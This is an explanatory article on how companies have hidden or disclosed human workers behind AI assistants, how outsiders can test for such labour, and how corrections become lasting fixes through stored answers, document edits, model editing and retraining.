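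Newer figures suggest a larger number but are harder to compare. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year* quotes a CNBC report from August 2025 that daily messages had passed 3 billion. In November 2026, OpenAI gave only a ratio of about one search-like query on ChatGPT for every five on Google. Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, explains that this counts each question that leads ChatGPT to search the web.

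Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools, puts Google's volume at 13.7 billion searches a day, using a Google figure from January 2025. If ChatGPT's search volume is about a fifth of that, as OpenAI says, it handles about 2.7 billion searches a day, not counting messages that don't involve a web search. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI hasn't explained how it made the comparison, and reports 1.2 billion active users. If that is a weekly count and each user sends as many messages as in mid-2025, the total is about 4.3 billion messages a day.

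| Daily volume | What it counts | Eight-hour shifts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | All messages, mid-2025 | 260,000 |
| 3 billion | All messages, August 2025 | 310,000 |
| 2.7 billion | Search-like queries only, estimate for November 2026 | 290,000 |
| 4.3 billion | All messages, estimate for November 2026 | 450,000 |

The last estimate could be too low. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, although new users may pull the average down.

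These estimates also assume that the company can pick out exactly the 1% of queries that fail. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. It would send 5.85% of all queries to people, and about 85% of those queries would not have needed help. At 2.5 billion messages a day, handling them would take about 1.5 million shifts a day, and the detector would still miss a tenth of the failures.

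A smaller service would need far fewer people. If the railway's assistant receives 5,000 queries a day, the same imperfect detector would send about 290 of them to clerks, and three clerks could handle those in a day.

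## Services in which people answered, and the claim that OpenAI was one

Several companies have offered assistants in which people handled a large share of the queries. Some disclosed this, and authorities have accused others of hiding it. In March 2022 an economist concluded that OpenAI was also secretly using people. He later withdrew the claim, but his mistake helps show what an outsider can and can't learn from a chatbot's answers.

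### Facebook M

Facebook launched M in August 2015 as a personal assistant inside Messenger, its chat app. A few hundred people in California could ask it to book a table, argue with their cable company or draw a picture. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*, software drafted a reply, and a contractor sent it if it made sense or wrote a better one if it didn't. The contractor's version also showed the software how it should have answered. Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs* reports that Facebook also recorded every step the contractors took.

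Some requests needed a person to do the whole job. In BuzzFeed News' *Using Parrots To Pull The Curtain Back On Facebook's M*, a reporter used deliberately convoluted wording to ask M to send a parrot to a journalist at a rival company. M arranged it, and the reporter asked the bird company who had placed the order. A woman calling herself M had phoned four or five times and had seemed to be somebody's personal assistant.

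A Facebook spokesperson told Business Insider, for its article *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders*, that "a few dozen" people worked on M. But users could not tell whether a person or the software was answering them at any given moment. A 2017 MIT Technology Review article, quoted on the blog Big Medium, describes a person invisibly taking over whenever the software could not work out a request.

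If "a few dozen" means 36 contractors and "a few hundred" means 300 users, M had one contractor for about every eight users. At that ratio, Messenger's 700 million users would have needed 84 million contractors. Fortune (2015) pointed out that this approach would not scale. Facebook expected the software to learn from the contractors and take over most of their work.

That did not happen. After M closed, it emerged that the software had never handled more than about 30% of requests by itself. Because this is a maximum, automation may have improved during the trial and still fallen far short. The Information's *Behind Facebook's Messenger Missteps* cites a person with knowledge of the planning, who said Facebook's researchers first expected M to need tens of thousands of queries before it could book a restaurant without human help. Their estimate for that one kind of task later rose to many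 millions.

Facebook shut down M on 19 January 2018. CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018) quotes Facebook as saying it had launched M to learn what people wanted from an assistant. ITPro's *Facebook bins M, its AI-powered virtual assistant* reports about 2,000 users, while other accounts give 10,000. Facebook offered the contractors new roles and kept "M suggestions", a simpler feature that proposes actions or short replies during a conversation. The Information had already reported that Messenger was turning to buttons of this kind after its bots and M had trouble fulfilling requests without human help.

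### Evorus, which let software take over gradually

M's contractors worked for a company that published little about their results. Evorus, a research system from Carnegie Mellon University, provides better figures. Huang, Chang and Bigham (2018), in *Evorus*, describe a five-month trial with 80 participants and 281 conversations. Up to five workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, joined each conversation. Workers and chatbots proposed replies, and the workers and a voting program judged them. Evorus sent a reply to the user once

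$$\text{upvotes} - 0.5 \times \text{downvotes} \;\geq\; 0.4 \times \text{active workers}$$

With four active workers, a reply needed a score of 1.6. A worker's own proposal automatically received one upvote, so one more was enough if nobody voted against it. With one downvote, a reply with two upvotes scored 1.5 and needed a third.

Evorus automated this work in three ways. It learned which chatbots suited which messages, it searched old conversations for a similar message and proposed the reply that had followed, and it learned to cast some of the votes. By the end, 12.44% of the chosen replies were automated, so people still wrote about seven in eight. Human voting had fallen by 13.81%, and the cost of each message had fallen by 32.76%.

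M and Evorus predate current language models, which could draft far more of the replies. Their results are now useful mainly as evidence that recording people's work is not enough to automate it.

### Google Duplex and Klarna

Google announced Duplex in 2018 to phone restaurants and book tables for users. It disclosed at the outset that the software could pass a difficult call to a human operator. In May 2019 Google told the New York Times that a person started about 25% of the calls and that people stepped in during about 15% of the rest. The combined share is

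$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.15 \approx 0.36$$

so people took part in more than a third of the calls. This is a snapshot from one year and does not show whether the share was falling. Google has kept the calling technology, and in 2025 it used it in a search feature that phones local businesses about prices and availability.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, uses people more openly, because customers can ask for one. In February 2024 it reported that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of its customer-service chats. People handled the other third. Klarna compared the assistant's work to that of 700 full-time agents.

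In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and that the company was recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. Later that year, Klarna put its assistant's work at the equivalent of 853 agents, and it had not returned to mostly human service. A company can give an assistant more work and still decide that it needs more people for the remaining queries.

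The comparison with agents is also Klarna's own estimate. It doesn't show how many conversations ended with the right answer, and a conversation in which the customer gave up might count as one the assistant handled.

### Presto and Nate

Solon (2018), in *The Rise of ‘Pseudo-AI’*, reports that some start-ups found it cheaper and easier to have people pose as software than to build the software. This lets a company test demand before its technology works, but users may share things they would not knowingly show to a stranger. Axios' *What we're reading* (2018) cites a Wall Street Journal investigation of products advertised as scanning users' inboxes with algorithms that sometimes showed private emails to people.

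Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The company advertised that the system took more than 95% of orders without human intervention. It later changed the claim to say only that restaurant staff did not intervene, which did not rule out help from workers elsewhere. Bloomberg reported in December 2023 that, according to Presto's filings, agents in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders.

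In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto had misled investors by claiming to eliminate human order-taking when most orders needed human help. The SEC ordered Presto not to break the relevant laws again but did not fine it. Presto's two percentages could both be accurate, since the first left out workers outside the restaurant, but a claim about automation is only informative if it counts everyone who works on the order.

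Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete purchases on any retailer's website with one tap. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. They allege that he told investors the app automated more than 90% of purchases when the true rate was effectively zero, and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. According to the indictment, he raised more than $40 million, and the company ran out of money in January 2023.

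These cases came to light through filings, insiders and investigations. An ordinary Nate customer saw only that the purchase went through.

### Smith's overnight corrections

Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College, thought GPT-3's answers showed that OpenAI was such a service. In January 2022 he published some of its foolish answers. He had asked it four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. It answered yes twice and no once, and once asked whether he had a TV. When he asked twice more on 18 March, it sensibly answered "no" both times.

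Smith had also just read OpenAI's description of InstructGPT, which mentioned the 40 contractors whose ratings had trained it. In Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion* (2022), he took this to mean that OpenAI employed 40 people to clean up GPT-3's answers by hand. To test the idea, he asked new questions on 18 March, predicted that the contractors would soon fix the bad answers, and asked the same questions the next day.

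The answers did improve. Asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, GPT-3 replied on 18 March that it depended on the situation, and on 19 March it recommended the match. It first explained that a box is easier to catch than an angry cat because boxes are much larger, and a day later it gave the better reason that a box doesn't move. Its answer on whether to use random numbers to grade students changed from "no definitive answer" to a firm no.

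Smith then changed the fire question slightly, asking whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire, and GPT-3's answer was evasive again. He took this to confirm that people had written answers to his exact questions.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, brought the claim to a wider audience on his blog. His original headline credited GPT-3's success to an army of people hired to fix its bad answers. He supposed that freelancers could fix the answers to thousands of queries a day. His readers, some of whom had worked with the model, offered other explanations.

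GPT-3's software normally sampled its answers, so Smith could have got a bad answer on the first day and a good one on the second by chance. One reader entered a fire question seven times and got seven different replies, three of which recommended only a match. Smith objected that he had repeated many of his questions. He said that when he asked about grading with random numbers, he got the evasive answer every time on the first day and the sensible answer every time on the second. This was a good objection, because chance alone would rarely produce such a consistent difference.

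**A different model.** Another reader tried Smith's questions on two versions of GPT-3. The answers from 18 March resembled those of text-davinci-001, which tended to hedge, and the answers from 19 March resembled those of its successor, text-davinci-002. The reader set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, to zero, so that it picked the most likely token each time and the answers were repeatable.

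The change of model, unlike chance, explains why answers to several unrelated questions improved on the same day. *Soylent AI is…people!*, published soon afterwards in Mind Matters, reports that OpenAI's test page used text-davinci-002 by default, so a visitor who changed no settings could have moved to the new model without noticing. The improvement between January and March has a similar explanation, since OpenAI made the InstructGPT models its default on 27 January 2022.

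This explanation is unproven, because Smith did not record which version he used and the reader compared only how similar the answers were. But it accounts for more of the evidence than hand correction does, and it does not assume a secret staff.

When Katyanna Quach, a reporter at The Register, asked OpenAI about the claim, a spokesperson replied that "OpenAI does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers." Companies accused of hiding workers can be expected to deny it, so the denial is weaker evidence than the match between versions. Smith accepted the denial and wrote that he had been mistaken, but he was still puzzled that the 18 March answer never appeared on 19 March, nor the 19 March answer on 18 March. Gelman changed his headline and added a note that his post had been misleading.

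Smith had also reported that, by 28 March, the question about random grades was getting a vague answer again. The answer suggested weighing students' effort and whether the method was fair. If an employee had stored a firm "no" for that question, it is not obvious why it would have disappeared nine days later.

Smith also mistook work on training data for work on live answers. Even if one of the contractors had written a training example about the campfire, nobody would have had to step in when he asked again.

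### Why GPT-3's confession proves nothing

Smith at least compared answers over time, whereas Eric Holloway, a fellow at the same research centre, asked GPT-3 itself in April 2022 whether an AI or humans were answering him. It replied that humans were. He kept asking, and *Soylent AI is…people!* prints the whole conversation as evidence that a team of people was choosing and adjusting GPT-3's replies.

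"Humans" is a plausible continuation after a question about who is answering, because people wrote nearly everything GPT-3 was trained on. The model had no access to OpenAI's offices or payroll. A model can repeat a fact about its own operation if the fact was in its training data or prompt, but it cannot observe whether somebody is editing its output.

Holloway's questions also suggested their own answers. When he asked whether GPT-3 offered the workers a choice of pre-written responses, the reply repeated his words with "yes" in front. The replies also agreed when he asked whether the human had stopped giving information, and when he then asked the human whether the job was enjoyable. The replies also included a claim to have lied on purpose, made when he pressed about a contradiction, and a claim to enjoy spending time with friends and family.

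One detail in the transcript counts against a human author. In several places GPT-3 wrote a question, including one about why it kept using bad grammar, and then answered it. A hidden worker would have little reason to do this. Holloway assumed that the workers had interjected, but a text predictor easily produces such questions because the most likely line after an answer in an interview is another question.

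Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh the confession. It multiplies the odds that people were answering before the reply by how much likelier the reply is if they were:

$$\frac{P(\text{people} \mid \text{reply})}{P(\text{no people} \mid \text{reply})} = \frac{P(\text{people})}{P(\text{no people})} \times \frac{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{people})}{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{no people})}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that software agrees with a leading question like Holloway's 90% of the time. Even if a hidden worker would admit the truth 95% of the time, the last fraction is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the confession barely changes the odds. A worker paid to pass as software would probably deny being a person, in which case a confession would be evidence that no person was there.

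Holloway repeated the claim in January 2023 in *Found! ChatGPT's Humans in the Loop!*. ChatGPT had told him in a single reply that GPT-3 needed no human intervention and that OpenAI's team was filtering and editing that response. It also told him that OpenAI acknowledged this in its documentation, but after a long search he found only advice that customers should have a person review outputs before using them. The claim about the documentation was the only one he could test, and finding no support for it was a good reason to doubt the others.

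Holloway also argued that the conversation was too coherent for software. He said that if ChatGPT alone had written it, he would be certain that human-level AI had arrived. That argument depended on his view of what software could do in 2023, and software has since become much more capable.

### Tests an outsider can run

To detect hidden labour, a test must give different results depending on whether people are involved. Smith's improved answers were equally likely with a new model or with hand correction, so they could not show which had happened.

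The tester should record the exact model version, the temperature and any instructions, and keep them the same on both days. Developers can often choose a dated version through a company's programming interface, while a consumer app may switch models without notice. The tester should also turn off web search, because an article about a model's foolish answer can supply the right answer the next day. If the answer still changes, a new version is less likely to be the cause, though a company can replace the model behind a name. Testing a downloaded model avoids this problem.

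A tester needs many answers from each day, because one is almost worthless. If *p* is the chance of a sensible answer, the chance of getting ten evasive answers in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%. So a model that gives ten evasive answers could still be giving sensible ones about a quarter of the time. If all ten answers the next day are sensible, chance is a poor explanation, because even at 26% this would happen about once in 700,000 sets of ten. Something has changed, but the count doesn't show what. The calculation assumes that the software is sampling, since at a temperature of zero ten identical answers carry little more information than one.

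Rewording a question can help show whether somebody has stored an answer to its exact wording, because a paraphrase should not retrieve that answer. Smith was right to try this, but he tried only one variation of the fire question, and he changed its meaning by replacing the bat with a box. A trained model may also answer one variant well and another badly, so the tester needs dozens of paraphrases, along with comparison questions that nobody has published or complained about. A new model should improve the answers to both groups, while a correction to one question should not improve the answers to the comparison questions.

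Software can also search stored answers by meaning, as Evorus did with old messages, and so recognise a paraphrased question. The tester can then change a detail that changes the right answer. If the railway has stored "no ticket needed" for a five-year-old, and the assistant gives the same reply for a seven-year-old, who does need one, it is probably reusing the stored answer. A model can make the same mistake without any stored answers, so this test also needs many examples.

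A person typing live would pass the last two tests, because they could understand a paraphrase and notice a child's age. Detecting live takeover therefore requires different evidence.

Slow replies can suggest that a person is writing them. A clerk who types 40 words a minute needs 90 seconds to write 60 words, while software can produce them in a few seconds. Quartz noticed "tell-tale delays" in some of M's better conversations. But long waits can also come from busy servers or from a model that generates long reasoning before it answers, and fast replies do not rule people out, since a worker can approve a draft with one click. Delays are stronger evidence of a person if they lengthen with the number of words or appear only on difficult requests.

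One test is to compare the number of staff with the volume of answers. In March 2021 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day, which is 45 million answers if each is assumed to be 100 words long. Forty contractors who each handled one answer a minute for eight hours would complete 19,200, or about 0.04% of them. They could not have been writing GPT-3's answers in general, and the gap is far larger for ChatGPT. But 40 people could easily have corrected the answers to a dozen questions from one well-known critic, so this test rules out Holloway's version of the claim much more firmly than Smith's.

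When a service carries out tasks such as phone calls, a tester can also check with the people it contacted, as BuzzFeed's reporter did by asking the bird company who had phoned. A tester can't do this with a chatbot that only returns text.

### Two predictions about corrected answers

The GPT-3 dispute produced two predictions that researchers can test on any model. If people write answers to particular questions and software stores them, the answers should fail when somebody rewords the question. If people's corrections train the model, the improvement should carry over to rewordings and perhaps to related questions. The table lists these predictions alongside the other explanations.

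| Explanation | The original question | Rewordings of it | Unrelated questions | Time to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Good and bad answers on both days | The same mixture | No lasting change | No change |
| A new model for other reasons | Often changes | Often change | Often change | May change for everything |
| A stored answer to the exact question | Fixed | Not fixed | No change | Fast |
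| Training on the correction | Usually improves | Improve, perhaps by less | Little change, if training was narrow | No change |
| A person answering live | Fixed while the person is there | Also fixed | Fixed if the person answers them too | Usually slower |

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model always answers a question wrongly before a correction and always correctly afterwards, while its rate of sensible answers to rewordings of that question rises only from 40% to 42%. That would suggest a stored answer. If the rate for rewordings rose to 75% and the rate for comparison questions stayed at 40%, training on the correction would be the better explanation. If both rates rose to 75%, the company has probably released a better model, and the correction may not have contributed to the improvement.

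## Turning a correction into a lasting fix

Suppose an employee has checked the parent's complaint about the five-year-old's ticket and confirmed that the assistant was wrong. The railway can put the correction in several places, from a stored reply to one question to the model's weights, which affect every answer. The table lists the fixes from most local to most general, and its times are rough estimates.

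| Fix | Time to release | Main cost | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | Minutes | An employee's time for each question | Delete the entry |
| Corrected document | Minutes to hours | An employee's time for each rule | Restore the old page |
| Remembered correction | Minutes | A longer prompt whenever it applies | Delete the entry |
| Model editing | Hours, with testing | Specialist work and access to the weights | Reload the old weights |
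| Fine-tuning | Days to weeks | Preparing examples, computing and testing | Reload the old weights |
| Reinforcement learning | Hours to months | A large, steady supply of feedback | Reload the old weights |

A more general fix can help more passengers, but it can also damage more answers, so it needs more testing.

### Fixes outside the model

**Stored answer.** The railway's software compares each question with a list and, if it finds a match, sends an approved reply without running the model. Exact matching misses paraphrases such as "Do I have to pay for my daughter, who's five?"

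Matching by meaning requires a minimum similarity score. Suppose the question about the daughter scores 0.86 (an invented figure, like the next one) against the stored question, "Does a five-year-old need a ticket?" The question "Does a seven-year-old need a ticket?" scores 0.95, because it differs by only one word. Any minimum low enough to match the question about the daughter also matches the one about the seven-year-old, who would then travel without a ticket. Stored answers work best when the wording is fixed, as when a passenger taps a ready-made question.

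**Corrected document.** If the assistant searches the railway's documents before answering, the employee can add the rule about children under six to the fares page. The model can then apply that one sentence to questions about a five-year-old, a seven-year-old or a couple with a toddler. If the age limit changes, the railway updates one page instead of dozens of stored replies. The employee should also correct the page on penalty fares, which says that every passenger must have a ticket. Otherwise the model may receive two contradictory passages.

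**Remembered correction.** The software can save a user's correction and add it to the prompt when a similar question comes up. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) did this with GPT-3. In the paper's example, a user asks which word is similar to "good", and GPT-3 answers "wood", which sounds similar. The user explains that "similar to" means "with similar meaning", and the software saves the question and the explanation. When the user later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the software finds the earlier question and adds its explanation to the prompt, and GPT-3 answers "amazed".

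GPT-3's output also showed how it had interpreted each question, for instance by describing "wood" as a homophone, so a user could correct a misinterpretation without knowing the right answer. This wouldn't have helped the parent, because the railway's assistant interpreted the question correctly but gave incorrect information.

Madaan and colleagues reported substantial accuracy gains on two word tasks and two ethical judgement tasks without retraining the model. They tested GPT-3, which is long out of date, with simulated users, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Products that save notes for later conversations work similarly.

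The method assumes that the model gets similar questions wrong for similar reasons. It might retrieve a note about five-year-olds when somebody asks about a dog, so MemPrompt included a step for ignoring irrelevant notes. If all passengers share one memory, an employee has to check each note, or one person's false claim could reach everyone. Notes also make prompts longer. A 60-token note that matches 500 questions a day adds 30,000 tokens to the model's daily input, and the total grows with every note.

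### How model editing works

Model editing changes a few weights so that the model gives a different answer without anything added to the prompt. It requires access to the weights, so a railway that rents a closed model can't do it.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Each layer of a language model contains a small network with two grids of weights, or matrices. ROME treats this network as a store of keys and values. When the model reads "Space Needle", the first matrix helps produce the key, a vector that identifies the subject. The second matrix, *W*, turns the key into the value, a vector that carries facts about the subject, such as its location in Seattle.

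Meng and colleagues ran a model three times on the same sentence to find where it recalls a fact. The first run was normal, and in the second they added random noise to the subject's name. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector from the normal run. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, where the model processed the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The small networks in the middle layers accounted for most of this recovery.

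ROME then edits a fact in three steps:

1. It finds the key by running the model on short texts that end with the subject's name and averaging the resulting vectors.
2. It searches for a value that would make the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages values that change the model's general idea of what the subject is.
3. It changes *W* so that the key produces the new value.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give a simplified formula for the last step:

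$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Here *k* is the key, *v* is the new value, and *v* − *Wk* is the gap between the new value and the one *W* produces now. In an invented example with vectors of two numbers, *W* starts by returning every key unchanged. The subject's key is (2, 1), and the new fact needs the value (2, 6). The gap is (0, 5) and *k*ᵀ*k* is 5, so

$$W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix}0\\5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

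The key (2, 1) now gives (2, 6), as intended. The key (1, −2), which is at right angles to it, still gives (1, −2). But the key (0, 1) overlaps with the edited key and now gives (0, 2) instead of (0, 1), so the edit has also changed the value the model retrieves for another subject.

ROME's full formula reduces this interference:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

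*C* is an estimate of how keys usually vary, made from Wikipedia text. Including it steers the change away from directions that many other keys share.

In a test on 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing with ROME and 99.8% afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning on each fact reached 99.6%, so the argument for ROME depends on how it affects the model's answers to other questions.

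ROME is also poorly suited to the railway's rule. It attaches a property to a named subject such as the Space Needle, but parents write "my son", "a toddler" or "a child of five", and each phrase produces a different key. The rule also depends on an age limit, which a single key and value don't represent.

### What thousands of edits do to a model

Each edit slightly disturbs other stored values, and the disturbances add up. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) describes 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model, made in 20 rounds of 100 using MEMIT, a successor to ROME that inserts many facts at once. The model tolerated the early rounds, but after the tenth, both the edits and its general language ability deteriorated rapidly until they had almost completely collapsed.

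AlphaEdit, published in 2025, is designed to prevent this. It takes a sample of existing facts and allows changes only in directions that their keys don't use. In the two-number example, it would protect the key (0, 1) by blocking any change that affects it. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's published success rates at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. The table shows the share of edited facts for which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

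| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

Choosing at random between the old and new answers would score 50%, so all four models did no better than chance at 5,000 edits. GPT-J's recovery is unexplained and may come from a fault in the evaluation.

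Other abilities also declined. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its ability to refuse unsafe requests while answering harmless ones declined sharply after about 5,000 edits. The edited models also wrote incoherent text, even at 2,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or a bug in the published code caused it. AlphaEdit mostly failed on two newer designs, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers are arranged differently.

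The newest results suggest that much of the damage comes from how these methods handle edits that arrive one after another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that inserting 10,000 facts together works far better than inserting them in sequence. Their method makes sequential editing produce the same weights as a single large batch. After *j* edits, the weights should be

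$$W_j = W_0 + B_j A_j^{-1}, \qquad A_j = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{j} k_i k_i^{\top} + \lambda_2 K_0K_0^{\top}, \qquad B_j = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{j} r_i k_i^{\top}$$

*W*₀ is the original matrix, *K*₀ holds the keys of existing knowledge, and *r_i* is the difference between the target value for edit *i* and the value *W*₀ gives. The two λs set the balance between learning new facts and preserving old ones. *A* and *B* are running totals, so a new edit adds one term to each, and the method revises the whole change instead of adding a separate one.

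Liu and colleagues also proved limits on how large the weights can grow. For methods that ignore earlier edits, the limit rises in proportion to the number of edits. For methods that take earlier edits into account, such as AlphaEdit, it rises with the logarithm of that number. For the new method, it stays constant. These are worst-case limits, but the measured weights followed the same order.

They tested the method on Qwen3-8B by making 10,000 edits, one at a time, using two sets of facts, CounterFact and ZsRE. Locality is the share of unrelated questions on which the edited model keeps its original answer. The last column shows the model's general knowledge after the CounterFact edits.

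| Edits | CounterFact success | CounterFact locality | ZsRE success | ZsRE locality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 11.3% | 94.8% | 38.2% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 9.9% | 93.4% | 37.8% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 8.8% | 90.9% | 37.2% | 70.5% |

The model kept most of its edits and its general ability, which earlier methods could not do at this scale. But its locality scores are a serious weakness. On CounterFact, locality was 11.3% after 1,000 edits and fell only 2.5 points over the next 9,000, so either the first 1,000 edits did most of the damage or the model scored poorly from the start. The mathematical guarantee also applies only when edits to one layer don't change the keys in later layers.

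*HiEdit* (2026), which edits different layers for different facts, includes a few examples of good answers after 20,000 edits, but these don't establish a success rate. Models that handle images as well as text appear more fragile, and *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports sharp declines after only 50 edits. Two methods in that study seemed stable after more edits, but only because they left unrelated answers unchanged while failing to make the intended edits.

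A railway with its own model could reasonably edit a handful of facts in it and test the result. It should keep the original weights and a list of the edits, so that it can undo an edit by reapplying the others to those weights. For thousands of changing fares, correcting documents is safer.

### Three kinds of training data

Retraining can change how a model handles whole groups of questions, but a complaint has to become training data first. The railway could record the parent's case in three forms.

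**Corrected answers.** The employee writes "Children under six travel free, so your five-year-old doesn't need a ticket", and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to give this answer. Software can sometimes collect such answers from people's ordinary work. *Echo*, described by Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), does this for a tool at Tencent Cloud that suggests code as programmers type. It notes the code before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer has finished editing the gap between them, and saves the code there. Another model then trims this code to the length of a useful suggestion. After the tool was trained on these examples, programmers accepted 35.7% of its suggestions, up from 25.7%.

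The company reported this figure itself. The method has the usual limits of feedback from edits, and it treats the finished code as correct, which it may not be.

**Preference pairs.** The railway can pair the corrected answer with the wrong one and train the model on the pair, either directly or through a reward model. The two answers should differ mainly in the fare rule, or the model may learn something else, such as writing longer answers.

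**Scalar rewards.** The company can instead give each response a single number. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the coding company Cursor does this for Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

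$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing the suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when *p* is above 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 at 40% and −0.15 at 10%. Nobody has to write a correct suggestion, but the reward doesn't show what was wrong with a rejected one.

The training method needs examples from the current version of the model, so each update makes the old examples less useful. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of opportunities to make suggestions stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer that they didn't want.

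### Learning from the user's reply

Researchers have long tried to learn from what users say next. Xu, Ung and colleagues built the FITS dataset for *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, published at the ACL conference in 2023. People talked to web-searching chatbots, rated their replies, identified what had gone wrong and described how to improve it. The researchers compared several ways to train on this feedback, and the best was Director, which trains one model both to write text and to classify it as good or bad. Those chatbots are now obsolete, and newer methods rely on a current model's ability to interpret a user's ordinary reply without labels.

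*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, March 2026) describes one such method. It uses self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own behaviour under better conditions, in this case after it has seen the user's reply.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that the answer should have been YES or NO only. The software gives the model the original question again along with the complaint, and calculates how likely the model now is to write each token of its original answer. It does not need to generate a new one. For token *i*, the training signal is

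$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where *x* is the conversation up to the answer, *o* is the user's reply, and *y*_{<i} is the part of the answer before token *i*. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.60 before the complaint and 0.03 after it. Its signal is log 0.05, or about −3.0. If the probability of "YES" rose from 0.70 to 0.84, its signal is about +0.18. Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. Because the model has to produce the better answer from *x* alone, it should later do so without waiting for a complaint.

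Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on about 50,000 exchanges from WildFeedback, the collection of conversations selected for signs of feedback. They also trained one model on a random sample of WildChat conversations. The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval uses a model to compare answers, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

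| Model and data | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard maths and coding prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random sample | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, fine-tuned | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
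| Olmo 3 7B, preference-tuned | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most scores rose, but many of the gains are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest improvement was Qwen3-4B's 8.2-point gain on AlpacaEval, but the model did worse on hard maths and coding prompts. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, many of which had disappointed users, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9, so the improvement did not come from copying those answers.

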